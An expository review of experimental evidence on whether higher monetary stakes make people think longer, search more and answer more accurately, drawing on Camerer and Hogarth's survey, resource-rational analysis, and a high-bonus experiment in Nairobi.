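# Do higher incentives make people think longer and search more? The experimental evidence

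## What raised stakes should do to thinking, and how experiments measure it

The stakes of a decision are how much a person gains or loses depending on its quality. Since at least the 1960s, economists and psychologists have run experiments to test how higher stakes affect people's thinking, mostly by paying them more for good answers. In *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, Camerer and Hogarth (1999) say economists presume that people work harder and more effectively when they earn more for good performance. Psychologists, they say, believe that most people already try hard without the money, and that extra effort often doesn't improve the answer.

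So the experiments test whether people think longer and search more when the stakes are higher, and whether their answers improve as a result. The same question comes up about AI systems because of a worry called edge instantiation, the claim that a strong optimizer's best solution tends to lie at an extreme its designers did not intend. If higher stakes make a system search further, it might reach such extremes more often.

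### Five things that can change

"Thinking harder" is a loose phrase. Experimenters measure at least five different things under that heading:

- time, meaning the seconds or minutes between seeing a problem and answering it, which is the usual stand-in for deliberation (thinking done before acting);
- the amount of information a person gathers, such as the number of prices or options they look at before choosing;
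- depth, or how many future steps a person considers before acting;
- breadth, or how many different kinds of solution a person considers or tries;
- accuracy, meaning how often the answer is right or how close it comes to the best one available.

Any of these can rise while another stays flat. Suppose a man can't find his passport. If his flight is next month, he checks the desk drawer for two minutes and goes to bed. If his flight is at seven tomorrow morning, he may search until two, but he may well spend those hours emptying the same drawer. His search is then much longer but no broader, and if the passport is in a jacket at the dry cleaner's, he is no more likely to find it. Someone else in the same situation might think for only ten minutes but several steps ahead: without a passport he needs an emergency appointment, the appointment requires a photo, and the photo booth at the station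 closes at nine.

In a laboratory experiment by Awasthi and Pratt (1990), which Camerer and Hogarth summarize, some people worked on judgment problems for no performance pay and others earned $2.42 for each correct answer. The paid group took 5.7 minutes instead of 4.2, about a third longer, but the share of people making errors fell only from 46% to 41%. Measuring only time would therefore have made the effect of pay look larger than measuring only errors. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) found that people making diagnoses with support from an AI system took 0.44 of a standard deviation longer when the stakes were raised, but that figure alone doesn't show whether their diagnoses got better.

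Researchers disagree about whether mental effort can be measured directly. The economists Smith and Walker (1993) compared it to quarks, suggesting that it may be impossible to observe directly and that researchers have to look for its traces in people's choices. Camerer and Hogarth disagree, and list more direct measures: response times, records of which information people look up, reasoning aloud, heart rate and pupil width. Pupil width can reveal extra effort that accuracy alone would miss. In Kahneman, Peavler and Onuska (1968), people listened to four-digit strings and repeated them back, adding 0 or 1 to each digit. Higher pay made their pupils dilate more, a sign of harder work, but their accuracy didn't rise because they were already getting 88% right at low pay.

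Depth of thinking is harder to measure than time, since planning is normally invisible. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (Consul, Heindrich and colleagues, 2021) used a task called the Mouselab-MDP to make planning observable. The participant sees a map in which every location hides a gain or a loss, and can click on a location to reveal its value for a fee. Once the participant starts to move along a path, no more clicks are allowed. The number of clicks measures how much the person planned, and the positions of the clicks show how far ahead the person looked. Clicks are still only a proxy, because a person can think hard between two clicks or click with very little thought.

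### The basic experiment

In the standard design, everyone works on the same task, and the experimenter varies whether a good answer earns nothing, a little or a lot. The experimenter assigns people to pay levels at random, so that the high-pay group doesn't fill up with people who were already keener or cleverer. The pay has to be a performance-based incentive, meaning that it depends on how well the person does the task. Even a generous flat fee for taking part doesn't raise the stakes, because people receive it whatever they answer.

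"Low" and "high" mean lower and higher within one experiment. Camerer and Hogarth included only studies that varied pay internally, because one study's low pay can exceed another's high pay. "Zero" means only that no money is at stake. People who volunteer for experiments tend to enjoy this sort of thing, and they may want to look intelligent even when they aren't paid for it.

Experimenters can easily change more than the pay by accident. Wright and Aboull-Ezz (1988) asked students to judge the distribution of test scores, ages and starting salaries among recent business-school graduates. The paid students had smaller errors than the unpaid ones (0.04 against 0.07), but only the paid students had heard about the rule that would score their answers, so knowing the rule could have caused the improvement. Camerer and Hogarth suggest separating the two effects by adding one group with the scoring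 rule but no money and another with the money but no scoring rule.

*Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) uses a modern version of the design with 1,236 students in Nairobi. Each student first answered questions on one well-known reasoning error for no bonus, and learned only afterwards that a second part, on a different error, could earn one. The researchers randomly assigned each student a maximum bonus of either 1.30 dollars or 130 dollars. The larger sum was more than a typical participant's monthly income. Because very high stakes are expensive, the researchers saved money by using every student in the unpaid condition. But the unpaid questions always came first, so practice or tiredness could affect the comparison between no pay and some pay. The comparison between the two bonus levels doesn't have this problem.

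### A model of when to stop thinking

On the usual account, more money should lead to more thinking because it makes a right answer worth more. Thinking takes effort, as well as time that could be used for something else. Each extra second improves the odds of a right answer, but by less and less, so a sensible person stops when the next second is no longer worth the effort and time.

This fits into a few lines of algebra. What follows is an illustration, with round numbers that come from no experiment. Let the probability of a correct answer after t seconds of thought be

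p(t) = a − b·exp(−t/T)

Here a is a ceiling, the best accuracy the person could reach with unlimited time. Skill sets it, or what Camerer and Hogarth call cognitive capital. The number b is how much thinking can add, so an instant guess is right with probability a − b. T governs the speed of the improvement: after T seconds the person has about 63% of the possible gain. If a correct answer earns S and each second costs c, the person wants to maximize

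S·p(t) − c·t

One more second of thought is worth (bS/T)·exp(−t/T), which shrinks as t grows. Setting that equal to c and solving for t gives the best moment to stop:

t* = T·ln(bS/(Tc))

Putting this time back into the first formula gives an accuracy of a − Tc/S.

In this example, the ceiling is 0.9, b is 0.4 (so an instant guess is right half the time), T is 60 seconds, and the cost is 0.1 cent per second, or $3.60 an hour.

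| Prize for a correct answer | Best thinking time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 15 cents | 0 seconds | 0.50 |
| 1 dollar | 114 seconds | 0.84 |
| 10 dollars | 252 seconds | 0.894 |
| 100 dollars | 390 seconds | 0.899 |

Raising the prize from 1 dollar to 100 dollars more than triples thinking time and adds about six percentage points of accuracy. The person is right to think longer, because the extra 276 seconds cost about 28 cents and six percentage points of a 100-dollar prize are worth nearly 6 dollars.

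Three predictions follow from this. The first is that time grows with the logarithm of the stakes, so every tenfold increase in the prize adds the same 138 seconds, whether the prize goes from 1 dollar to 10 or from 10 to 100. For simple judgments, it is well supported that people take longer when the stakes are higher. *The samplr package*, which presents software for modeling human judgment, notes that people typically take longer when instructions or incentives emphasize accuracy. That the increase is logarithmic is a much more specific claim, and testing it requires at least three levels of pay.

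Another prediction is that this person's accuracy never passes the ceiling of 0.9, however large the prize, and that nearly all of the improvement comes while the stakes are still small. Camerer and Hogarth's count of experiments roughly fits this pattern. Effects appeared more often when pay rose from zero to low than when it rose from low to high.

The best time to spend depends only on the ratio of the stakes, S, to the value of time, c, so it doesn't change if both rise in proportion. In an exam with a fixed time limit, for example, a minute spent on one question is a minute lost to the others. If every question becomes worth a hundred times as much, the lost minute is worth a hundred times as much too. An experimenter who raises the pay for every item in a timed session might therefore see no change in time per item, even from people who care a lot about the money.

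### How well the model fits

The curve has decent support. De Boeck and Jeon (2019), in *An Overview of Models for Response Times and Processes in Cognitive Tests*, describe the same exponential approach to a limit, where the growth rate represents speed and the limit is the maximum accuracy a person can reach. *Dynamic combination of sensory and reward information under time pressure* fitted a similar curve to data from people who judged visual displays within six time windows, from 0.7 to 4.2 seconds. That curve stays at chance briefly, then climbs. *Decoupling speed and accuracy in an urgent decision-making task reveals multiple contributions* cites the psychologist Wickelgren's description of the typical shape as an initial delay, a steep rise, and a ceiling that more time doesn't raise. The illustration above leaves out the delay. Including it would add a constant to the best time and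 make very small prizes not worth any thought.

But these curves describe what happens when somebody else controls the time. When people choose how long to take, De Boeck and Jeon report, slower answers are often no more accurate. Accuracy tends to rise with response time up to a point and then fall, plausibly because people linger on questions they are stuck on. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) found opposite patterns in people and AI reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. On the same grid puzzles, people's successful attempts were longer than their failed ones, while the models wrote more when they failed. A correlation between time and success is therefore poor evidence of what more thinking would achieve, which is the main reason to assign the stakes at random.

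Experimenters have also tested what happens when c goes up. Kira, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making*, had participants judge which way a field of dots was moving. They gained a point for each correct answer and lost one for each error. Partway through, without telling them, the researchers began cancelling some trials if no answer came by a hidden deadline. They set the deadlines to catch about 10% of trials at the participants' earlier pace. The participants became faster and less accurate, as the model predicts. Only four people took part, though each completed thousands of trials, so the result is better evidence that people can adjust this way than that most people do.

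Time pressure can change how people search, as well as how long. In *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty*, 99 online participants chose repeatedly among uncertain options. Under time pressure, uncertainty had less influence on their choices and they repeated earlier choices more often. The model above can't represent this because its only variable is t, so it treats an hour spent searching one drawer the same as an hour spent searching the whole flat.

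The model also has no way for high stakes to do harm. The ceiling stays fixed as S rises, so more money can only help or do nothing. To account for choking under pressure, which means performing worse because more depends on the performance, the ceiling would need to drop or the curve to flatten as the prize grows. *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Reasoning* takes up the theoretical question of how much human reasoning fits a cost-benefit model at all. It works out which properties a reasoning process must have before its stopping point can count as a weighing of costs against value. These properties are weak and intuitive, which supports using such models for a large class of problems, though not for every case.

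### Resource-rational analysis

There is a whole research program built on trade-offs of this kind. A way of thinking is resource-rational if it makes the best trade-off between the value of a better decision and the cost of the thinking. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best strategy for a given mind as the one that maximizes

expected value of the result − expected cost of the thinking

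where the cost includes whatever else the person could have done with the same time and attention. Consul and colleagues use a version for planning tasks, in which a strategy's score is its expected reward minus a fixed cost for each planning operation. The illustration above has the same form, except that its only choice is when to stop. In resource-rational analysis the choice is among whole strategies, including crude ones such as taking the first option that is good enough. Higher stakes might then make a person switch to a different method altogether.

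Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution, learning and development have mostly found the good strategies already, and that people use one of them when they face a decision. Nobody in this program assumes that people solve equations first. The predictions about stakes are therefore less precise than they look in the algebra. Someone whose habits suit everyday decisions may not find a new strategy during an hour in a laboratory, even when offered a month's income.

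The researcher specifies the problem and assumes which mental operations people can use and how much time and effort each takes. The researcher then derives the best strategy, compares it with what people do, and revises the assumptions where the two differ. Lieder and Griffiths report that in simple perceptual tasks that reward people for points earned per second, people gather too much information before deciding, despite their reputation for deciding too quickly.

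One objection is that the revising step makes the approach too forgiving. If people don't think any longer when the prize is a hundred times larger, a theorist can always conclude that their cost of thinking was higher than assumed. Lieder and Griffiths call the approach a methodological device and say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. The objection is much weaker when the experimenter sets the cost, as with the fee for each click in the Mouselab task, because a theorist then has far less room to adjust that cost after seeing the data.

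## How pay, effort and skill combine: the survey of 74 experiments

If skill limits accuracy, the effect of higher pay depends on how close people already are to that limit and whether more effort brings them closer. Camerer and Hogarth built their 1999 survey around this idea. They also wanted to settle whether experiments need performance-based pay, and by the late 1990s there were enough experiments to test this. They found no experiment published in the *American Economic Review* from 1970 to 1997 without such pay, while psychologists often ran theirs without it.

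### What they counted

To be included, a study had to vary pay within the experiment and report enough detail for Camerer and Hogarth to classify its result. They took the studies they knew of or came across, and added every article that varied pay and was published in one of four leading economics journals from 1990 to 1998. This was not a random sample, and they write that readers are entitled to treat the survey as "an informed essay or collection of conjectures".

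A count of the table in Camerer and Hogarth's working paper gives 82 entries. Pay improved average performance in 22 of them, had no effect on the average in 27 and hurt it in 9. In another 16, pay changed or might have changed behavior but there was no right answer to compare it with, and in the other 8 something else changed along with the pay. Six studies appear twice, so the table covers 76 studies, two more than the 74 that Camerer and Hogarth say they reviewed. Three of those six (Ashton 1990, Glucksberg 1962, and Hogarth and colleagues 1991) appear under both "improve" and "hurt" because pay helped in one version of the task and hurt in another.

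"No effect" is therefore the most common result, as Camerer and Hogarth say in their abstract. But among the 58 entries with a right answer, the results differ by kind of task. The breakdown below uses their three broad families of task, though a few entries could go in more than one.

| Kind of task | Pay helped | No effect on the average | Pay hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment, memory, problem solving, clerical work | 14 | 4 | 8 |
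| Games, bargaining and markets | 7 | 17 | 0 |
| Individual choices, e.g. between gambles | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Most of the "no effect" entries come from games and markets. Seven are ultimatum games, in which one person proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Camerer and Hogarth think people's offers depend on how selfish they are and how well they understand their bargaining position, and that a bigger sum changes neither much. When people had to remember, judge or work something out, pay usually changed average performance, though in 8 of 26 cases it made it worse. So the headline result is true of the whole collection but a poor guide to tasks that depend on thinking.

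Extra effort can improve performance on one task much more than on a closely related one. Libby and Lipe (1992) showed auditing students a list of 28 accounting controls, such as a rule for handling spoiled checks. Students who earned money for each correct item spent about three minutes longer than those who didn't. They recalled 12.0 controls instead of 9.8, but when they only had to recognize the controls on a new list, they got 16.3 instead of 15.8.

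An improvement doesn't always mean that people thought more. In probability-matching experiments, people bet repeatedly on which of two lights will come on. If red comes on at random 60% of the time, the best policy is to bet on red every time, but people tend to mix their bets. Siegel, Siegel and Andrews (1964) found that the share of bets on the likelier light rose from 70% with no pay to 93% at the highest stakes. Camerer and Hogarth's explanation is that always betting on red is boring, and money makes people put up with it. Pay can also displace other motives. About 31% of people said they would buy a product such as a juicer when asked hypothetically, but only 9% bought when the purchase was real.

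### Capital, labor and the stagecoach problem

Smith and Walker had already proposed an economic explanation for this, the labor theory. It holds that people dislike mental effort, as they do physical effort, but do more of it for more money and make smaller errors as a result. They drew on 31 studies to argue that answers cluster more tightly around the theoretical best when pay rises.

Camerer and Hogarth think the labor theory overlooks that volunteers often enjoy thinking anyway, and that effort only helps if a person's skills suit the task. They therefore add cognitive capital (know-how) and "production" (what the task requires). Their example is the stagecoach problem, in which a traveler wants the cheapest route across a map of towns.

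Suppose there are five rows of towns between the start and the destination, with three towns in each row. The coach stops at one town per row, and every leg has its own fare. One way to find the cheapest route is to list all 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 routes and add up the six fares for each.

The other way is to start from the destination and work backward. For each town in the last row, you write down the fare to the destination. For each town in the row before, you compare the total fares for the three ways onward and write down only the cheapest. You repeat this row by row until you reach the start. This uses each of the map's 42 fares once. A sixth row of towns would triple the number of routes to 729 but add only nine fares to check when working backward.

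Both methods give the right answer. The person listing routes uses a lot of labor and little capital, while the person working backward does the reverse. With a bigger prize, the first person may get through more of the list before giving up, but the second would have finished anyway. The bigger prize probably won't lead the first person to start working backward. Camerer and Hogarth say useful know-how tends to build up over days or years, while an experiment lasts one to three hours.

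Experimenters can sometimes teach people the skill they need. Camerer and colleagues (1993) taught some participants in a bargaining experiment to reason backward from the last round, and those participants behaved differently from the ones without the lesson. The method was easy to learn, but people hadn't come up with it on their own. What people learn by practice may not carry over to a new situation. In Kagel and Levin's auctions (1986), bidders in groups of three gradually learned to bid less, because the winner tends to be whoever has overestimated the prize the most. This danger is greater with six bidders, so they should have bid even lower, but they bid higher.

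On this account, pay should have little effect when a task is so easy that nearly everyone does well, or so hard that nearly nobody has the skill for it. Samuelson and Bazerman (1985) gave people a hard problem about bidding for a company whose seller knew more about it than they did. Playing for real money did not change the typical bid.

Pay should also improve performance most among people who already have the relevant skill. In Awasthi and Pratt's experiment, the modest overall drop in errors came from people who scored high on a perceptual test. Their error rate fell from 44% to 21%, while the others didn't improve. Rydval (2005), in *Capital and Labor Effects in a Recall Task*, looked for the same pattern in Libby and Lipe's data on 117 students. He counted students as knowledgeable if they had taken more accounting courses than the median or had any auditing job experience. The knowledgeable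 students recalled 12.5 items on average, compared with 9.2 for the rest. This gap of 3.3 items was slightly larger than the effect of pay, which added at most 2.5 items across all the students.

Among the knowledgeable students, recall rose from 10.3 items without performance pay to 14.3 if they heard about the money just before recalling, and to 13.2 if they heard before memorizing. Among the less knowledgeable, recall went from 8.9 items to 7.5 if they heard just before recalling and 11.1 if they heard before memorizing, and neither change was statistically significant. Rydval acknowledges that the difference between the two groups' responses wasn't significant either. With only 15 to 26 students in each cell, the results are weak evidence for the framework.

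The framework's weakness is that it can explain almost any result after the fact. If pay had no effect, one can say the task was too easy or too hard. Camerer and Hogarth call it a loose framework and leave the details for "another day". It becomes a proper theory only when researchers measure skill separately, as Rydval tried to, and predict in advance who will respond to money.

### Is the first dollar the one that matters?

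The table supports Camerer and Hogarth's observation that introducing pay has an effect more often than raising it. In the 33 entries that include an unpaid condition, pay helped 15 times, made no difference 10 times and hurt 8 times. In the 25 that only compare lower pay with higher pay, higher pay helped 7 times, made no difference 17 times and hurt once.

But the two sets contain different tasks. Of the 17 comparisons of low and high pay that found no effect, eight are bargaining experiments, where there is little reason to expect more pay to matter. Excluding the bargaining experiments, pay helped in 15 of the 32 entries that had an unpaid condition (47%) and 7 of the 17 that didn't (41%), so most of the gap in improvements disappears. Introducing pay still did harm more often than raising it did, though it is hard to conclude much from 17 entries.

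Experiments that test several pay levels on one task are better evidence, but their results differ. Riedel, Nebeker and Cooper (1988) paid people bonuses for copying questionnaire data onto forms. Workers with a bonus did better than workers without one, but the size of the bonus made no difference across five levels. Craik and Tulving (1975) paid about 3, 8 or 17 cents (in 1997 money) for remembering words, and accuracy was 65%, 64% and 66% respectively. In the two-light betting experiment, by contrast, the larger improvement came at the top of the pay scale.

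Practice can have some of the same effects as higher pay. Smith and Walker ran auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, and varied the stakes from nothing up to 20 times a base rate of 58 cents. One earlier session of experience narrowed the spread of bids about as much as a tenfold or twentyfold increase in pay (Camerer and Hogarth give both figures in different passages). For committee decisions, Camerer and Hogarth cite an effect of experience equivalent to a hundredfold increase. But they guess that in a typical experiment, one session has about the same effect as doubling or tripling the pay.

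### Answers bunch together

Higher pay often reduced the variance of people's answers, even when the average did not change. Fiorina and Plott (1978) had five-person committees choose a point on a two-dimensional map. Each member earned more the closer the committee's point was to their own favorite, at a rate of either a few cents or a few dollars per unit of distance. Game theory predicts roughly which point such committees should choose. With the higher pay, the variance around that point fell from 20 to 7, while the average moved much less.

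Among these experiments with a clear best answer, Drago and Heywood (1989) found the largest drop in the spread of choices. The best number to choose was 37. When players earned only about 9 cents more by choosing 37 than by choosing 0, their average choice in the last reported round was 48.7, with a variance of 964. When they earned 84 cents more, the average was 37.2 and the variance was 51. The standard deviation therefore fell from about 31 to about 7.

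Camerer and Hogarth suspect that money reduces variance by getting rid of thoughtless answers from inattentive people. There are exceptions, such as Samuelson and Bazerman's company problem, where the variance of bids went up. People there had a reason to try harder but no idea what to do.

Higher pay usually makes people's answers less spread out, which is some evidence against the idea that high stakes lead to extreme solutions. But in these tasks an unusual answer was usually a bad one, and the spread of answers across people doesn't show how many options each person considered. Camerer and Hogarth point out that in creative work such as research, one person's discovery can be a discovery for the whole group, so losing the outliers may matter much more there.

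### The formula that people abandoned

Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) designed a task in which extra effort was useless. Participants saw the grades of 20 students and predicted which had won honors. The experimenters gave them a simple formula, told them it was right 70% of the time, and warned them that it would be hard to beat.

People who earned nothing for correct predictions mostly used the formula. People who earned 10 cents for each one tended to drop it and rely on their own judgment, and they did worse. How much worse is uncertain, because Camerer and Hogarth give the scores as 66% unpaid and 63% paid in their text, but as 70% and 64% in their table. They interpret the result as more effort leading to worse answers. That's plausible, but nobody measured effort in this experiment, and perhaps the paid participants were more tempted to gamble on beating the formula.

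Ashton's study of bond ratings shows the same thing more clearly because it includes people with and without a formula. Both groups were offered the same prize, about 121 dollars for each of the top two performers. The prize raised the number of correct ratings from 4.64 to 5.58 among people without a formula and cut the variance roughly in half. Among people with a formula, it lowered the number from 6.38 to 6.04 and nearly doubled the variance. The unpaid people with a formula still did better than the paid people without one.

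Hogarth and colleagues found that the scoring rule matters as well. Their participants predicted an outcome from two clues and learned from feedback. Pay improved their accuracy when the rule was lenient about errors. When it punished errors harshly, pay made them experiment more, and their overall performance fell. This is one of the few cases in the survey where higher stakes clearly led people to try more things. (Pay also slowed people down on insight problems, whose solution requires an unorthodox idea.)

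### How far to trust the count

Counting studies for and against treats a tiny experiment the same as a large one. The count also depends on what qualifies as an effect, and Camerer and Hogarth didn't apply a consistent standard. They list Harrison (1994) as an improvement, though the result had a p-value of 0.14, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in seven. They list Fiorina and Plott as "no effect" on the average, though the committees' average distance from the predicted point fell from 2.5 units to 1, with p-values of 0.08 and 0.11.

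A more serious problem is that small experiments miss small effects. Yechiam (2024) calculates how often this happens in *Behavioral economics enhancers*, a review of meta-analyses. Suppose pay improves performance by 0.2 of a standard deviation (d = 0.2), so that the average paid person does better than about 58% of unpaid people. Only 17% of experiments with 100 participants would find a significant effect, and the rest would be recorded as "no effect". An experimenter would need nearly 800 participants for an 80% chance of finding it.

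Camerer and Hogarth warn that a proper meta-analysis, which pools the experiments' numerical results instead of counting their conclusions, might find an effect where their count doesn't. But low power can't easily explain the nine experiments where pay hurt. If pay always helped a little, an experiment with 100 people would almost never find significant harm. Some of the nine results may be flukes, and Camerer and Hogarth encourage researchers to try to replicate them, but it seems more likely that pay does real harm in at least some tasks.

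The sums were also small, often a few cents per answer or a few dollars in total. Camerer and Hogarth saw little reason to expect much from very large sums, but that was a guess at the time. The Nairobi experiment tests it directly, with a bonus of more than a month's income. Camerer and Hogarth also argue that laboratory results may understate what incentives do in ordinary life, because people's skills stay more or less fixed during a session, while someone who faces higher stakes for a year can take a class, ask for advice or practice.

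### Other reviews, before and after

According to Camerer and Hogarth, three reviews from the same years reached fairly similar conclusions. Bonner, Young and Hastie (1996) found that incentives often helped in tasks that take little skill, such as spotting typos, but found weaker evidence of benefits for memory and judgment and essentially none for problem solving. Hertwig and Ortmann (1998) found almost always modest effects in ten studies from one psychology journal. Jenkins and colleagues (1998) ran a meta-analysis of 47 studies. Most of the 41 that measured how much people produced, generally in clerical tasks, found significant gains, but the six that measured quality found weak effects at best.

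Later meta-analyses in psychology have found more favorable results for pay. Yechiam reports that Condly and colleagues (2003) found an average effect of d = 0.60 on cognitive tasks across 45 studies, and that Garbers and Konradt (2014) found d = 0.34 across 146 studies. Both found that pay improved quality about as much as quantity, which contradicts Jenkins and colleagues. Shaw and Gupta, two members of the Jenkins team, apparently changed their minds. Their 2015 paper, *Let the evidence speak again!*, argues that financial incentives work better than people had thought.

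Journals prefer striking results, so the published average effect of incentives tends to be too high. *Financial Incentives and Performance* (Cala, Havranek and colleagues, 2022) collected 1,568 estimates from economics experiments and corrected for this publication bias. In the field, the corrected effects were zero or tiny, whatever the task or the size of the reward. In the laboratory, they were positive but weak. This counts against the argument that laboratory results understate the effect of pay, because people in the field would have had more chance to build up skill.

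Most of these figures mix mental work with other kinds. The best-studied test of thinking in particular is the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short questions whose obvious answers are wrong. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. Most people answer 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5. If higher stakes make people stop and think, they should also raise scores on this test.

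Brañas-Garza, Kujal and Lenkei (2015), in *Cognitive Reflection Test*, gathered 118 studies with 44,558 participants and found no significant effect of pay, as did the version published in 2019. This result is less informative than the huge sample suggests, because they compared studies that paid with studies that didn't, and such studies differ in many other ways. Their estimates for the three questions were −2.6, +0.3 and +4.0 percentage points, each with a standard error of nearly five points, so they could easily have missed a small benefit. They also had no data on how much people earned or how they earned it.

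Yechiam and Zeif (2023), in *Revisiting the effect of incentivization on cognitive reflection*, pooled only studies that tested paid and unpaid people side by side. Across 2,836 participants, pay had an effect of d = 0.21. Pay also had a significant effect in the larger dataset once they removed the studies that hadn't strictly used money as the reward. The side-by-side comparison deserves more weight because it doesn't depend on guessing which differences between studies to adjust for.

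Pay has similar effects on other reasoning errors. In the conjunction fallacy, people judge that a woman with a history of activism is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Yechiam reports that pay had an average effect of d = 0.19 across 11 studies of this error. In anchoring, an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates toward it. The correlation between that number and the prices people named was 0.31 without pay and 0.16 with full pay.

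These results are compatible with the boldest claim in the 1999 survey, that no replicated study had made a violation of rational choice disappear just by raising the stakes. An effect of 0.2 makes an error somewhat rarer, but most people still make it. The effect does count against the idea that money has no influence on such errors. For reasoning problems that people get wrong by answering too quickly, the most reasonable reading of the evidence is that incentives help a little, and the estimate might shrink further after the kind of correction that Cala and colleagues applied.

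It is still unclear whether higher pay improves people's answers by making them think for longer. According to Yechiam, no study had tested this. *Attention and Social Learning* (2026) comes close in one narrow task, in which people spent 20 rounds trying to identify the outcome of a coin toss. Those with higher stakes took 12 seconds longer per round and were right 69% of the time instead of 63%. An extra ten seconds was associated with a 3.2-percentage-point increase in accuracy, about the same as ten rounds of practice. If the extra time caused that increase, it would account for nearly four of the six points. But the participants chose how long to take, so the correlation is weak evidence of the effect of the extra time.

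## Time spent and errors made when the prize is a month's income

When higher pay doesn't improve people's answers, either they didn't think any harder or thinking harder didn't help. Experimenters can tell which only if they measure effort as well as accuracy.

Kahneman and Peavler (1969), whose experiment Camerer and Hogarth summarize, measured effort by the width of people's pupils. Participants listened to a tape of eight digit-noun pairs, such as "3-frogs". They then heard a digit and had to name its noun. The right noun earned 1 cent for some digits and 5 cents for others. When people learned that 5 cents were at stake, their pupils widened from 3.99 to 4.04 millimeters, compared with 3.97 to 3.98 for 1 cent. The difference is tiny but unlikely to be chance (p < 0.01). People got 55% of the 5-cent nouns right and 18% of the 1-cent nouns.

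That is a very large effect for four cents. But the nouns that paid less seem to have been on the same list as those that paid more, so people may have neglected them to concentrate on the others. The experiment is good evidence that people put more effort into what pays more, but much weaker evidence that paying 5 cents for every noun would have tripled the total.

Wider pupils don't always come with better answers, as the experiment with four-digit strings showed. In a later experiment, 58 students in Cologne drew balls from two urns and won either 3 or 12 cents for each ball of the right color. After some draws, the best policy was to switch urns after a win and stay after a loss, the opposite of what most people feel like doing. The students' pupils widened more when the prize was 12 cents, but they chose the wrong urn about 40% of the time with either prize. The bigger prize may have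 made each win more vivid and so strengthened the urge to stick with the winning urn. Pupils also widen with excitement, but here the difference between the two prizes disappeared after the last draw, when there was nothing left to work out.

In the experiments by Awasthi and Pratt and by Libby and Lipe, paid participants took longer, but the benefits were modest or limited to one kind of task. The sums were also small. Libby and Lipe paid 10 cents per item, plus $5 for each of the top five students. An economist could object that this is too little to make people think hard. Thaler (1986) described colleagues dismissing laboratory findings with the argument that "If the stakes are large enough, people will get it right."

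### A bonus of 13,000 shillings

Enke and colleagues tested that argument in Nairobi, Kenya, so that they could afford stakes that were large for the participants. The standard bonus was 130 shillings ($1.30) and the high bonus was 13,000 ($130). The median student had a monthly income of 12,000 shillings and spent 10,000. They estimate that the two bonuses were equivalent to about $23.50 and $2,350 in the United States.

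Each student answered two unpaid questions and then two for a bonus. The lab picked one of the bonus questions at random, and the student won the bonus if that answer was right. 636 students could win the standard bonus and 600 the high one. The students had up to 100 minutes and none used all of it, so spending longer on one question didn't force them to spend less on another.

The students seem to have believed the bonus was real. The lab has a strict rule against deceiving participants, and its staff repeated that everything in the instructions was true. Afterwards, about two-thirds of the students recalled the exact size of their bonus, and the results were very similar when Enke and colleagues analyzed only those students.

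A weakness of the design is that everyone in a session had the same bonus. The lab worried that students would otherwise compare payments and feel cheated. The analysis accounts for similarities among each student's answers, but not for anything that students in the same session shared, such as a noisy room. The estimates may therefore look somewhat more precise than they are.

### Four errors in six tasks

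The first error is base-rate neglect, or ignoring how common something is. In one question, 1% of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. The student has to give the probability that a woman who tests positive has cancer.

One question asks how likely it is that a woman who tests positive for cancer has it, and many people's answers are far too high. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, but so do about 95 of the 990 healthy women. Only 8 of the roughly 103 positive tests, or 7.8%, come from women with cancer. Besides this abstract version, there is an intuitive one that gives the same information as numbers of women, with a diagram, which does part of the calculation for the student. Enke and colleagues also used a matching pair of questions about car accidents. To win the bonus,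 a student's answer had to be within two percentage points of the right one, but the researchers' analysis counted answers within five points as correct.

The second error occurs in a puzzle called the Wason selection task. A friend says that in his deck, every card with an even number on one side is green on the other. Four cards show 3, 8, green and brown. The student has to turn over only the cards that could prove the friend wrong. These are the 8, which might be brown on the back, and the brown card, which might have an even number on the back. A common mistake is to turn over the green card, although nothing on its back could prove the friend wrong.

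In the intuitive version, the student has to enforce the drinking age of 18 in a bar. The cards show a beer, a soda, a 16-year-old and a 25-year-old. Most people can see that they need to check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink. The logic is the same as with the colored cards.

The third task was two questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test. One was the bat-and-ball question with prices in shillings. In the other, 5 nurses take 5 minutes to measure the blood pressure of 5 patients, and the student has to work out how long 10 nurses need for 10 patients. The correct answer is 5 minutes, because each nurse still measures one patient, but the tempting answer is 10.

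The last error is anchoring. The computer asked for the last digit of the student's phone number. If it was 4 or lower, the student typed the first two digits of their year of birth, which gave 19 or 20. Otherwise they typed 100 minus those digits, which gave 80 or 81. This number was the anchor. The student then said whether light takes more or fewer minutes than that to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, and estimated how many minutes it takes.

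### More time, but almost as many mistakes

Students spent 39% longer on each question when the bonus was 13,000 shillings, an average of 72 extra seconds. The table shows results for each task, calculated from Enke and colleagues' estimates. The last column is the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, so a larger gain is hard to reconcile with the data.

| Task | Seconds per question, standard bonus | Seconds per question, high bonus | Correct, standard bonus | Correct, high bonus | Largest plausible gain |
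|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 157 | 213 | 38% | 48% | 18 points |
| Base rates, abstract | 303 | 445 | 11% | 8% | 4 points |
| Base rates, intuitive | 369 | 560 | 25% | 33% | 18 points |
| Cards, abstract | 175 | 227 | 19% | 14% | 3 points |
| Cards, intuitive | 106 | 135 | 59% | 62% | 14 points |

In the anchoring task, students took 98 seconds at the standard bonus and 24 seconds longer at the high bonus. Each extra point in the anchor raised their estimates by 0.49 points at the standard bonus and 0.51 at the high bonus, so the higher bonus did not reduce the anchor's effect.

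The increases in time spent are statistically significant in all six tasks, but the gain in accuracy is significant only for the Cognitive Reflection Test. That gain is about 0.20 of a standard deviation, almost the same as Yechiam and Zeif's pooled estimate. One significant result out of six would be fairly weak evidence on its own, but its agreement with earlier experiments makes it more believable.

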